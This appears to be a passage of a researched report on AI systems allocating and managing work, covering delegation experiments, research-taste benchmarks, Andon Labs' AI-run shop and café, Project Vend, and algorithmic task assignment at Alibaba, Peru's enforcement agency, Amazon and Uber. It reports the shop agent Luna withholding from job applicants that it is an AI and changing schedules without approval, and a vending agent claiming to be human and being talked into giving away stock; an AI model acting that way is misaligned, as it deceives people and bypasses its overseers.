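Software did reasonably well at delegating problems that it recognised as too difficult. Customers in these chats waited longer but were about as satisfied as those who dealt with a person throughout. Software did badly when it delegated because of a customer's mood. It usually noticed frustration late in a chat, and the workers who then took over wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other chats. Wang and colleagues think the workers had concluded that there was little they could still do to help. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier.

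Some of the difference must come from the customers. The company assigned workers to the AI at random but couldn't control which customers were angry, and a customer who has already lost patience will probably leave a low rating whoever answers. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, such as the type of problem and how long the customer had used the service, but they couldn't match customers' moods during the conversation. Customers whose chats the AI completed alone gave low ratings even though they were no more likely than others to come back with the same problem, so they may have disliked talking to a machine.

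Across all the chats, the workers with an AI finished 3 percent faster, without a significant change in ratings. Ratings from customers with harder requests, which never went to the AI, rose slightly, by 0.09 points compared with the other group. The workers also switched away from these chats less often. So dividing the work helped the customers who still got a person, while customers with simple requests got faster but less satisfying service, and the overall ratings showed neither effect.

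### Choosing which work is worth doing

A research group might have fifty ideas and enough computing power to test only five. If it picks badly, even excellent engineers will spend a month on experiments and learn nothing from them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at this kind of choice. It set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or adjusting an existing model, and gave each researcher, human or AI, 40 hours on one of the specialised chips that AI developers use. Researchers could describe experiments and study the results, but they couldn't write the code. A separate AI agent wrote it and wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, couldn't use AI to help them choose. At least two experts attempted each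 problem, and the study compared the models with the best of those attempts.

This experiment is close to an ideal test of allocation because the human and AI bosses had the same jobs, budget and worker. However, the worker was an AI system, so neither boss had to manage people.

The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved with 40. The margin of error ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is fairly clear but the size of that lead is uncertain. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

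The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest first measured how much the results varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. The experts also tended to change one thing at a time, while the model bundled several training runs together and therefore seldom abandoned a bad idea halfway through.

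None of the model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. Novelty therefore doesn't explain who won, but the finding shows that the test mostly rewards combining and adjusting known methods.

A more serious limit is that every problem came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid how the score was calculated on four of the problems, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, went from slightly more efficient than the experts to about half as efficient. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so they might have struggled as well. Still, most managers work without such a score. A head teacher choosing between a reading scheme and a new playground may wait years for the result and then be unable to tell what caused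 it.

TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve and doesn't test whether the problem was worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) comes closer to testing that decision. It shows AI models two proposals for AI safety research and asks them to pick the better one. An AI wrote all the proposals, and experienced researchers had already scored them. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Several models that lead on other tests did little better than guessing.

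The test behind this apparently large gap favours people. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77 percent by having them discuss their disagreements and keeping only pairs with strong opinions and a clear difference in scores. The models then had to reproduce those opinions. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the researchers could agree and still be wrong. Each model's result also has a margin of error of about ten points.

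The two tests suggest that AI is better at choosing the next step towards a fixed goal than at choosing the goal. They don't prove it, because one judges choices by measured results and the other by expert opinion. If the 53 percent is typical, a laboratory might improve its choice of projects as much by having its researchers argue before they vote as by consulting an AI.

### The allocation that nobody has tested

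AI most clearly outperforms people at two kinds of allocation: sorting many similar cases when it can predict its own errors well, and choosing experiments when a score quickly shows which ones worked. Both are narrower than what most managers do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, found that more than 70 percent of the experiments it covered used simple, well-defined tasks.

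The rule about keeping what you are sure of applies to someone who could do the task and has to decide whether to pass it on, so it also leaves out much of a manager's job. A site manager who doesn't lay bricks has to know which of her bricklayers is good at arches, and she can't work that out from knowing her own limits. None of these experiments asked an AI to share out work among several people with different skills. It isn't obvious whether an AI or a human manager would do this better, since an AI could compare thousands of finished walls but might lack the manager's local knowledge.

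None of the experiments tested experienced managers either. The people who delegated poorly in Fügener's experiment were online workers classifying pictures of animals and objects. Managers may have learned to delegate through practice, although Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training and experience barely improved how well people judge their own abilities.

The workers in these experiments also had little reason to resist the AI. The travel planners told it truthfully what they wanted because they were planning their own trips. But an employee who expects the hardest jobs to go to whoever is best at them has a reason to hide her ability. Human managers face the same problem, and researchers haven't compared how well they and AI systems deal with it.

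Finally, the experiments were too short to show how a division of work changes the people who do it. Fügener's participants worked for about an hour, and Alibaba's experiment ran for 17 days. If an AI keeps all the easy cases, new workers will have to learn on the difficult ones. With an allocation that gets 87 photographs classified correctly this year, the number might be lower in ten years, once the people who learned on easy photographs have retired.

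## What happened when AI agents hired and managed people

Experiments on allocation give the AI tasks and people to do them, but the manager of a new shop has to find both. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco to see whether an AI agent could do this. The company took out a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to set up a shop and run it profitably, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna ran at first on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers, staff and customers by email and telephone.

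Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, wanted to find out what an AI manager can and can't handle, and to use the results to improve tests of AI systems. Backlund told the Observer that they were "quite sure" AI would become capable of managing.

### Opening the shop

Luna designed the brand, picked the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna spent about $13,000 in the first month.

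*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published under Luna's name two weeks after the opening, reports that the agent ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals to sell art on consignment, and changed the staff schedule without a person's approval. When a checkout tool broke, Luna turned to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs who advise it. An agent's own account of its independence is weak evidence, and some visitors got the opposite impression. A reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp any decision. The two accounts may describe different kinds of decisions, since people reviewed the one that could have led to a lawsuit but don't seem to have checked the greeting card order.

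Some early purchases went wrong. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because of the location menu on the review site Yelp. It couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the merchandise varied slightly. These errors cost little, and a person standing in the shop would have avoided most of them.

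Luna's worst early mistake in managing people came the day after the opening, when it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if somebody could come in. Drawing up a rota for a handful of people is a simple problem that software has handled for years. Luna had already drawn one up but failed to keep it, and a spreadsheet would have been enough to store it.

### Hiring by telephone

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. That was sensible for a shop, but it also excluded the applicants who would have best understood their AI employer.

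Others may not have known they were dealing with an AI, because Luna didn't always disclose this unless an applicant asked directly. It explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since this would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones before they had read about the role. That makes sense as a way to recruit, but it isn't very honest. Applicants who care about working for a person need the information because it might put them off.

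Luna also paid the women $2 an hour less than the man it hired, SUCCESS (2026) reported in April. With so few employees, the gap can't show that sex was the reason. Luna negotiates pay with its staff, so the man may have asked for more. Many human employers end up with the same gap this way. In the same month, Luna saw from camera footage that an employee was checking a phone during a quiet hour, and it added a rule about phones to the staff handbook.

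The phone rule shows that Luna could watch a worker, compare the worker's behaviour with its own goals and write a policy, but it was much less reliable at applying its existing policies.

### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

Luna wrote the first version of the handbook six days before it hired the worker it later dismissed, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's coverage. Under the attendance rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.

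The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when alone on the rota, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna's own rule required a warning after three late arrivals in a month, a number the worker would have reached around the fourth shift at that rate. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the rest pass, but those six were enough to require a warning if three of them fell in the same month.

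Andon Labs explains that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model works with the text it is given, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes elsewhere and look them up again. The handbook still existed, but nothing prompted Luna to look for it. The company considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are worse at retaining knowledge for long and at acting unprompted.

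*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes problems besides the employee's lateness. The employee once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna, the AI manager, agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were going to a different shop, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to mind the store.

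Accounts differ on how Luna responded during these months. The Next Web describes escalating warnings and extra training. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes a lenient manager that routinely forgave the worker. 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of Perrigo's reporting, adds that colleagues recalled Luna telling staff not to worry too much about being late. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were informal, and a worker who was reprimanded one week and reassured the next might reasonably have taken neither seriously.

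In July an Andon Labs staff member intervened, telling Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning. When the staff member replied that people had already spoken to the worker about the problem without success, Luna recommended dismissal. The table shows who did what.

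| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the attendance rule | Luna |
| Recorded 6 of the 17 late arrivals | Luna |
| Noticed that nobody was applying the rule | Andon Labs' staff |
| Asked whether the worker was the right fit | Andon Labs' staff |
| Recommended a formal warning | Luna |
| Reported that earlier talks had failed | Andon Labs' staff |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation | Andon Labs' staff |
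| Told the worker | Andon Labs' staff |
| Recommended a replacement | Luna |

Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but acknowledged that it "had to remind her to act". Delivery apps had removed workers automatically for years, so the new element was a language model weighing the case. Luna chose between a warning and dismissal, but people decided that there was a choice to make, and they favoured dismissal by asking whether the worker was really the right fit. A human manager would also take that question from an employer as a hint.

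By then Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the staff's prompts, they show how a model responds when someone asks about dismissal, but not whether it would have raised the issue itself after the fourth shift, as a shop owner needs a manager to do.

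According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna left the dismissal conversation to people, saying it was best done in person. It then moved quickly to fill the vacancy, too quickly in Andon Labs' view. It recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had already missed an interview, which was an odd choice because the previous worker had been dismissed for unreliability.

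Petersson said that a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier. He is probably right, which runs against the common fear that AI managers will be merciless. But he doesn't expect the leniency to last, because developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. This case can't show whether AI managers will end up lenient or ruthless. An AI manager that loses track of its rules is lenient by accident, and better memory would make it stricter even if the rules stayed the same.

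### The people on the shop floor

The employees mostly describe Luna as a boss who is barely present. One who had worked part-time at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". A colleague's dismissal hadn't unsettled him, since he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to make the shop profitable.

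Felix Carson, a clerk there, gave IEEE Spectrum a similar account. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while Carson and his colleagues do the physical work. He said it was almost as if he were running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look at something in the back room because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a stray coaster and asked him to pick it up.

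In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Luna has some formal authority over Carson, but he has much of the real authority. He knows whether there is a customer in the shop and whether the object Luna is asking about is a coaster, so he decides which instructions deserve attention. Human managers also depend on what their staff know, but a human manager would have stopped asking about the coaster after walking over once to look. Staff also take Luna's requests less seriously after each mistaken one.

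Carson still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees need time off, but he was less positive about the arrangement as a whole. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which carries his comments to Time in Ukrainian, reports that he found the experience sickening and was there because he needed a job. He added that the industry has the money to do anything it likes, but that being able to do something is no reason to do it. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that employees used the words "nauseating" and "disgusting".

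A worker can, without contradiction, find an AI boss easygoing and still object to having one. Luna may also seem easygoing largely because Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop, guarantees their pay and says it would intervene if Luna did anything illegal or unethical. Few people who work for an app have comparable protection.

### What the shop earned

Luna has missed its only target. By mid-August the balance had fallen from $100,000 to about $61,200. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and its lack of business sense. In September SFGate's reporter found that about $60,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, let alone the shop. When IEEE Spectrum's reporter met Carson an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

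Part of the trouble was that buying things was hard. SFGate's reporter, who wanted a can of Olipop soda, wasn't allowed to pay the clerk and had to order from Luna by telephone. Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops. When John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, visited in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take any form of payment. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions. The two mugs they eventually received were broken.

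Poor allocation of work caused this failure as much as the technology did. A clerk at the counter could have taken a card payment in seconds, but the shop reserved the task for Luna, which did it slowly and sometimes couldn't do it at all. An owner who cared only about profit would have given the task to the clerk within a day. Andon Labs had a reason not to, since customers talking to Luna are part of the experiment, so some of the lost sales are a cost of the research and not evidence of how well an AI can manage.

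Rent could explain much of the loss. If the lease cost $7,500 a month and Luna paid it from its account, five months of rent would come to $37,500, almost the entire loss to mid-August. The shop's sales would then have roughly covered its stock and other expenses, and a human manager with the same lease and the same visitors might have lost as much. Andon Labs didn't open a second shop under a human manager, so the accounts don't show how much of the loss came from Luna's management rather than the rent.

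The latest news of the shop comes from *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), a podcast published on December 2 by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. An accompanying photograph shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2. A button on the shop's tablet displays $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has lost nearly $34,000 since mid-September, far faster than it was losing money before. It could equally be total sales since April, which would be respectable for a shop with so few customers.

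Luna is hard to judge as a manager because it has now run on at least three models, each of which took over the shop, the notes and the name from the one before. The lost rota, the July dismissal and whatever happens this Christmas are the work of different models, so the record shows how the job has been done over time more than how well any one model does it.

### A café and several vending machines

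Andon Labs also set up a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which made similar mistakes. Willison (2026) describes some of them in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, drawing on the company's own account. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf visible to customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame".

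Mona's solution to the tomato problem, canned tomatoes, would have been reasonable for soup. It took into account how long cans keep but not that canned tomatoes are unsuitable for sandwiches. The staff caught the errors because they could see the kitchen and felt free to laugh at their boss. Baristas with a wide zone of indifference, the range of orders a worker follows without question, would have put the eggs in the oven as Mona suggested.

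The café's AI manager did handle some duties that human owners find difficult. Fortune (2026) reports from an interview with Petersson that the company's agents hire staff, manage supply chains and pass government labour inspections. Inspections suit an AI system because the requirements are written down and someone else asks for the documents. A manager gets no such prompt about practical facts, such as the café having no stove.

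Andon Labs' agents have done best with vending machines. In Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. At first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, the partners gave it a better model, software to track customers and stock, and a way to send payment links. They also expanded to New York and London. Revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, though Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. In late 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their office to give away its whole stock.

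In June 2026 Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent at Anthropic's office. If he is right, the same company's agents went from losing money on vending to matching people in about a year, and it would be rash to assume that the shop's first eight months show the best an agent can do. But the early vending business was very small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines and just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 a machine.

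A vending machine is also easier to learn to run than a shop. It has a few dozen products, customers who work in the building and no staff to schedule, and a wrong price becomes apparent within days. A shop manager gets slower and less clear feedback. A customer might leave without buying because of the stock, the telephone or the weather, and when an employee is late, the manager has to decide how to respond. Better software for stock and payments fixed much of what went wrong in Project Vend, but a better stock list wouldn't have prevented Luna's worst failures in managing its staff, which came from not using information it already had.

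### Hiring a stranger for one errand

Andon Labs' agents manage the same few people for months. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets an agent hire somebody for a single task instead. People list their skills, location and price. An agent connects to the site through a software interface, as programs once did with Mechanical Turk. It then either contacts a person directly or posts a task with a fee. The worker does the job, sends proof such as a photograph, and receives payment through the site.

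Many more people have registered than there are tasks for them. Registration shows that people want the money, not that agents need their help. If 100,000 people sign up and the site lists 1,000 tasks, each for one person, at least 99,000 of them will get no work.

The number of tasks is a better measure of demand, but it still overstates how often AI systems delegate to people. A person can type a task into the site herself or tell her agent to post it, and either way she has already decided to hire someone. The agent makes that decision, which separates AI delegation from Amazon's old marketplace, only when she gives it a broader goal and it works out that it needs a person's help, as with the courier who delivers a signed contract.

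A task posted through the site's software interface looks the same whether the person or the agent thought of it. Agents can also use a browser, so some tasks posted through the ordinary web page may come from them. Counting postings by how they arrive therefore can't show how many came from agents acting without a person's instruction. Finding that out would require the agents' logs and their users' requests.

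Luna's requests to Carson are trivial, but they are clearer evidence of delegation. In one case there was no coaster to pick up, but Luna decided from a photograph that there was and gave the job to a person, without anyone at Andon Labs telling it to.

### Five abilities of a manager

The Manager Agent that Masters and colleagues describe must be able to break up a goal, assign the tasks, monitor progress, adapt to changes, and keep everyone with a stake in the result informed. They treat the job as a game in which no player can see the whole situation.

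Luna's record is uneven across the five tasks. It broke up the goal well, turning a one-sentence instruction into a shop with stock, staff and a mural within weeks. It assigned work reasonably well once it had the right people, though it kept the job of running the till for itself. It monitored staff poorly. It had cameras and a log of late arrivals, which is more information than many shop managers have, but it didn't connect what it saw with the rule that made it important. It rarely adapted until somebody pointed out a problem. It communicated constantly, but sent customers contradictory instructions.

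Like the GPT-5 agents in Masters and colleagues' simulation, Luna had difficulty balancing several aims. Luna pursued each aim well enough when the latest message was about it, but neglected the others. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the two tests used different models and the simulation lasted far less than eight months. A simulation can run 20 workflows under the same conditions and score each one, which a real shop can't do. But a real shop can reveal problems that a simulation's designers are unlikely to anticipate, such as an employee going out for snacks after the boss has said no.

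In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform its own agents run on, so that other people can let an agent run a business with access to email, a phone, a bank account and a browser. The company says it wants many more real-world experiments than it could run alone. Twenty similar shops with the same rent and budget, half of them run by human managers, would provide far more evidence than Luna can. But the owners would have to publish their accounts and every message in which a person reminded the agent of its own rules. Andon Labs disclosed such messages because it studies failures, but a business that has lost money under an AI manager may prefer to keep them private.

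## How people fare when software assigns their work

Luna has too few employees to show how workers in general fare when software assigns their work. Larger groups are also hard to study, because the same software often monitors their work and sets their pay. If a courier is worse off under an app, the cause may be the order of her deliveries, the time limit on each one or the rate per parcel. To isolate the effect of assignment, researchers have to change who assigns the work and keep everything else the same.

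### The same tasks from a person or a screen

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, where pickers earn an hourly wage to collect goods from the shelves using lists of about 20 items. For 15 days, a randomly chosen half of the pickers scanned a barcode to receive each list, while the other half got theirs from a person. According to the Olin Blog, published by Washington University in St. Louis's business school, that person was secretly following the same algorithm. The two groups therefore did equally hard work for the same pay, and differed only in who seemed to have assigned it.

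The average picker who used the barcode rated the assignment process as fairer than roughly five-sixths of the other group did, a difference of about one standard deviation. They also worked 16 to 18 percent faster. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with different workers gave similar results. According to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the extra speed to the pickers' belief that the procedure is fair, whether or not its results are.

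UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the experiment involved only 50 workers, who had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. Both arrangements were therefore new to them. The barcode may have made them faster, or they may have slowed down because they suspected the person of favouritism. Alibaba also gained more than the pickers did, because at an hourly wage that increase in speed cuts the labour cost of each item by 13 to 15 percent while the pickers' pay stays the same.

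### When the assignments themselves change

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested the use of an algorithm to assign cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a backlog of cases against companies. In August 2023, 56 of the agency's legal analysts, chosen at random, received case lists from the algorithm, while managers chose the cases for another 39. The algorithm spread the work evenly and took account of each case's complexity and legal deadline. It drew up lists for 34 people the agency hadn't hired yet, so it could not match those cases to anyone's strengths.

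When managers assigned the cases, analysts finished about 40 percent of them by the end of the year. Assignment by the algorithm lowered the chance of finishing a case on time by about 5 percentage points, a difference that luck alone would produce 7 percent of the time. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so the analysts who got their cases from managers don't seem to have worked faster by being careless. Ferreira and Cermeño León found that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, and that the algorithm did not match cases to experience in this way.

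Software helped when it only gave advice. Showing analysts a suggested completion date raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned.

The experiment may overstate how well managers assign work, because they had fewer analysts than usual and could take more care over each. The algorithm was also a fixed optimisation procedure, whereas an AI agent could have asked the new analysts what they knew about mining law. Still, the result shows why equal shares can be unfair. If two analysts each get 15 cases, the one who has never handled a mining case will need longer to finish them. The researchers measured output, not stress or satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the analysts minded.

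### Pace and injuries in warehouses

Evidence on injuries comes from warehouses where robots changed the whole job, including its pace. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* describes a study of more than 140 Amazon warehouses by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran. Severe injuries, such as broken bones that keep people off work, were 40 percent lower in warehouses with robots than in traditional ones. Sprains, strains and other less severe injuries were 77 percent higher, and the increase was sharpest during busy periods such as the winter holidays.

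These percentages imply that robots raise total injuries wherever less severe injuries are more than about half as common as severe ones. If a traditional warehouse has 10 severe and 20 less severe injuries a year, a similar one with robots would have 6 and about 35.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those who worked with robots said the job was less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast. They also described more repetitive work, which led some to burn out and others to "zone out". The robots took over the long walks, which had probably given people's wrists and shoulders a rest.

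An older report, cited by the blog OnLabor, differs from the newer study on severe injuries. It found that the serious injury rate in 2019 was 54 percent higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others. That figure isn't adjusted for other possible differences between the sites, such as size, products and how they classify injuries, so the newer study is the better guide. Amazon told Fortune (2023) that injury rates in its buildings had improved significantly.

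The speed target seems to cause more harm than the assignments. Amazon could let software choose the next item and still require fewer items an hour, though it would lose some of the productivity it bought the robots for.

### Waiting time and pay on Uber

In early 2023 Uber began to change how it pays drivers in Britain. Until then, it had based fares on time and distance and given drivers 75 percent. Under the new "dynamic" pricing, it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their records. The table gives average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance.

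| Hours counted | Year before the change | Year after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available on the app | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time on a trip or driving to a pick-up | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

About four-fifths of the fall in drivers' hourly pay came from extra waiting, for which Uber pays nothing. Drivers were on a trip or heading to one for about 60 percent of their time on the app before the change, but only 53 percent afterwards. If the share had stayed at 60 percent, pay per hour on the app would have fallen by 66 pence instead of £3.14.

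The waiting may be due to an excess of drivers rather than to the assignment rule. Drivers told the researchers that many newcomers had joined, and even a perfectly fair dispatcher can't keep everyone busy when there aren't enough trips. But Uber controls how many drivers it admits, and idle drivers cost it little while shortening passengers' waits.

Pay also became harder to predict. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on trips from before the change, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day. These models predicted pay poorly after the change, but models trained on newer trips did well. So pay still followed a pattern, but drivers' years of experience no longer helped them guess it. Uber's cut still averaged 25 percent, but it now varied widely and exceeded half the fare on some trips. Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid.

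Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The study has no group of drivers who stayed on the old system, so other changes may explain part of the difference. The drivers had signed up through a campaigning organisation, Worker Info Exchange, and may have had more complaints than most drivers. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

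### Impartial rules and missing reasons

The Alibaba pickers trusted an algorithm that Uber drivers would probably have doubted. A picker earns the same wage whichever list she gets, so she has little to lose from a bad one. A driver's income depends on each assignment, and she can't see what the app offered other drivers.

One driver told Binns and colleagues about wondering, when no trips arrive after a few refusals, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" and deciding to accept the next trip, however poor. There may have been no passengers nearby, but a driver who is given no reason can't rule out punishment. Drivers can therefore feel pressure to accept trips even if the software has no rule about refusals.

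Fixed rules also remove a supervisor's discretion, which can help or hurt a worker. Suppose a picker with a sore shoulder asks for lists from the lower shelves. A supervisor can agree at once. When software assigns the lists, the picker can get them only if somebody has programmed it to allow for injuries or given a person the power to override it. But a supervisor could keep the easy lists for friends, and that may be the suspicion that Alibaba's barcode removed.

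Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 435 Uber drivers for *Analyzing the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Managerial Algorithms* and found that those who considered the matching and rating of drivers fair were also more satisfied with the job. The survey can't show whether perceived fairness increases satisfaction, since satisfied drivers may judge everything more favourably.

People can also feel that a decision is fair without knowing how it was made. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 1,157 people played an online puzzle game and were told that an AI manager would give the best player a 50-pence bonus, but the software picked the winner at random. Winners thought much better of the manager than losers did. Among the losers, those who had read that the manager was a strong problem-solver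 rated it as fairer than those who had read that it struggled with complex problems. Workers' sense of fairness is therefore weak evidence that a system treats them fairly, though it may determine whether they complain.

### Knowing the lowest pay each worker will accept

Suppose a company has three parcels, each worth £14 to it once delivered. Three couriers can take one parcel each, and their minimum rates are £6, £8 and £11. If the company has to offer everyone the same rate, it earns the most by offering £8, which two of them accept. A rate of £11 would get the last parcel delivered, but the company would then keep only £3 on each. Now suppose its software has learned each courier's minimum and makes private offers.

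| Offer | Parcels delivered | Company keeps | Couriers get above their minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 to everyone | 2 | £12 | £2 |
| Each courier's minimum | 3 | £17 | £0 |

More parcels arrive, and the third courier gets work she would otherwise have missed. But the company takes the entire gain, and the courier who is most desperate for money earns the least for the same job. Human employers also try to pay desperate workers less, but no manager can remember what thousands of people accepted on a given night.

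Software could find the lowest pay each courier will accept by lowering its offers until the courier refuses. Couriers can defend themselves by refusing offers they would otherwise accept, which works if they all do it, but a courier who tries it alone loses parcels to the others. A published rate for each job would also protect them, because the company would have to offer everyone the same amount.

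The audit doesn't show that Uber pays each driver the least that driver will accept. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the company sets pay for each trip using factors it hasn't disclosed. However, drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered than other drivers did. One would expect the opposite if the software were making lower offers to the most willing drivers.

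Workers may also accept low pay more readily when a machine decides it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) asked 382 people to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. A manager rated each of three attempts as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the worker nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents per attempt. An AI manager that applied rules devised by people paid 18 cents, yet its workers felt about as fairly treated and as motivated as those with human managers. Pay based on the workers' ratings of their own skill would have averaged about 28 cents, so the human managers weren't simply being generous.

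This tolerance had a limit, as workers were less motivated and felt less fairly treated under another AI manager that paid only 11 cents. The experiment tested ratings and pay rather than task assignment, lasted about 40 minutes and prevented workers from talking to each other. Warehouse staff who can compare their pay might react more strongly.

### Losing the skill to do or judge the work

An AI system that does the easy parts of a job also changes what people practise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment with 40 telemarketing sales agents in which a chatbot did the early part of the work and left the harder part to people. Highly skilled agents reported more motivation and freedom, while less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale.

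Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry that even experienced people will lose their skills. Someone who handles only rare emergencies no longer sees the routine cases that show what normal looks like, but is still responsible for the result. Without this experience, a person might be unable to judge the work they delegate.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI systems sometimes give people tasks the systems would otherwise keep, and accept the "minor inefficiencies" that result. For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress and choose tasks slightly beyond their current ability. It might supply a template at first and later withdraw it. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest asking experts to explain their judgements or list in advance what could go wrong, so that the experts do more than click a button.

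In the earlier example with 100 photographs, the AI kept 75 and labelled 70 of them correctly, whereas the person would have labelled 53 of them correctly. If the AI gave her ten of the 75 at random for practice, the pair could expect just under 85 correct labels instead of 87. The AI could prevent this loss by labelling the ten as well and correcting her mistakes, so the practice would take only her time. A hospital can do the same with scans, but the method is impractical for work such as boiler repair, where the job would have to be done twice.

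Someone also has to pay for practice time. An employer that trains people well may lose them to a rival that spent nothing on practice, so each firm has a reason to provide too little of it. Workers paid a fixed sum per task lose income on slow practice tasks unless the employer makes up the difference.

### What people say they want

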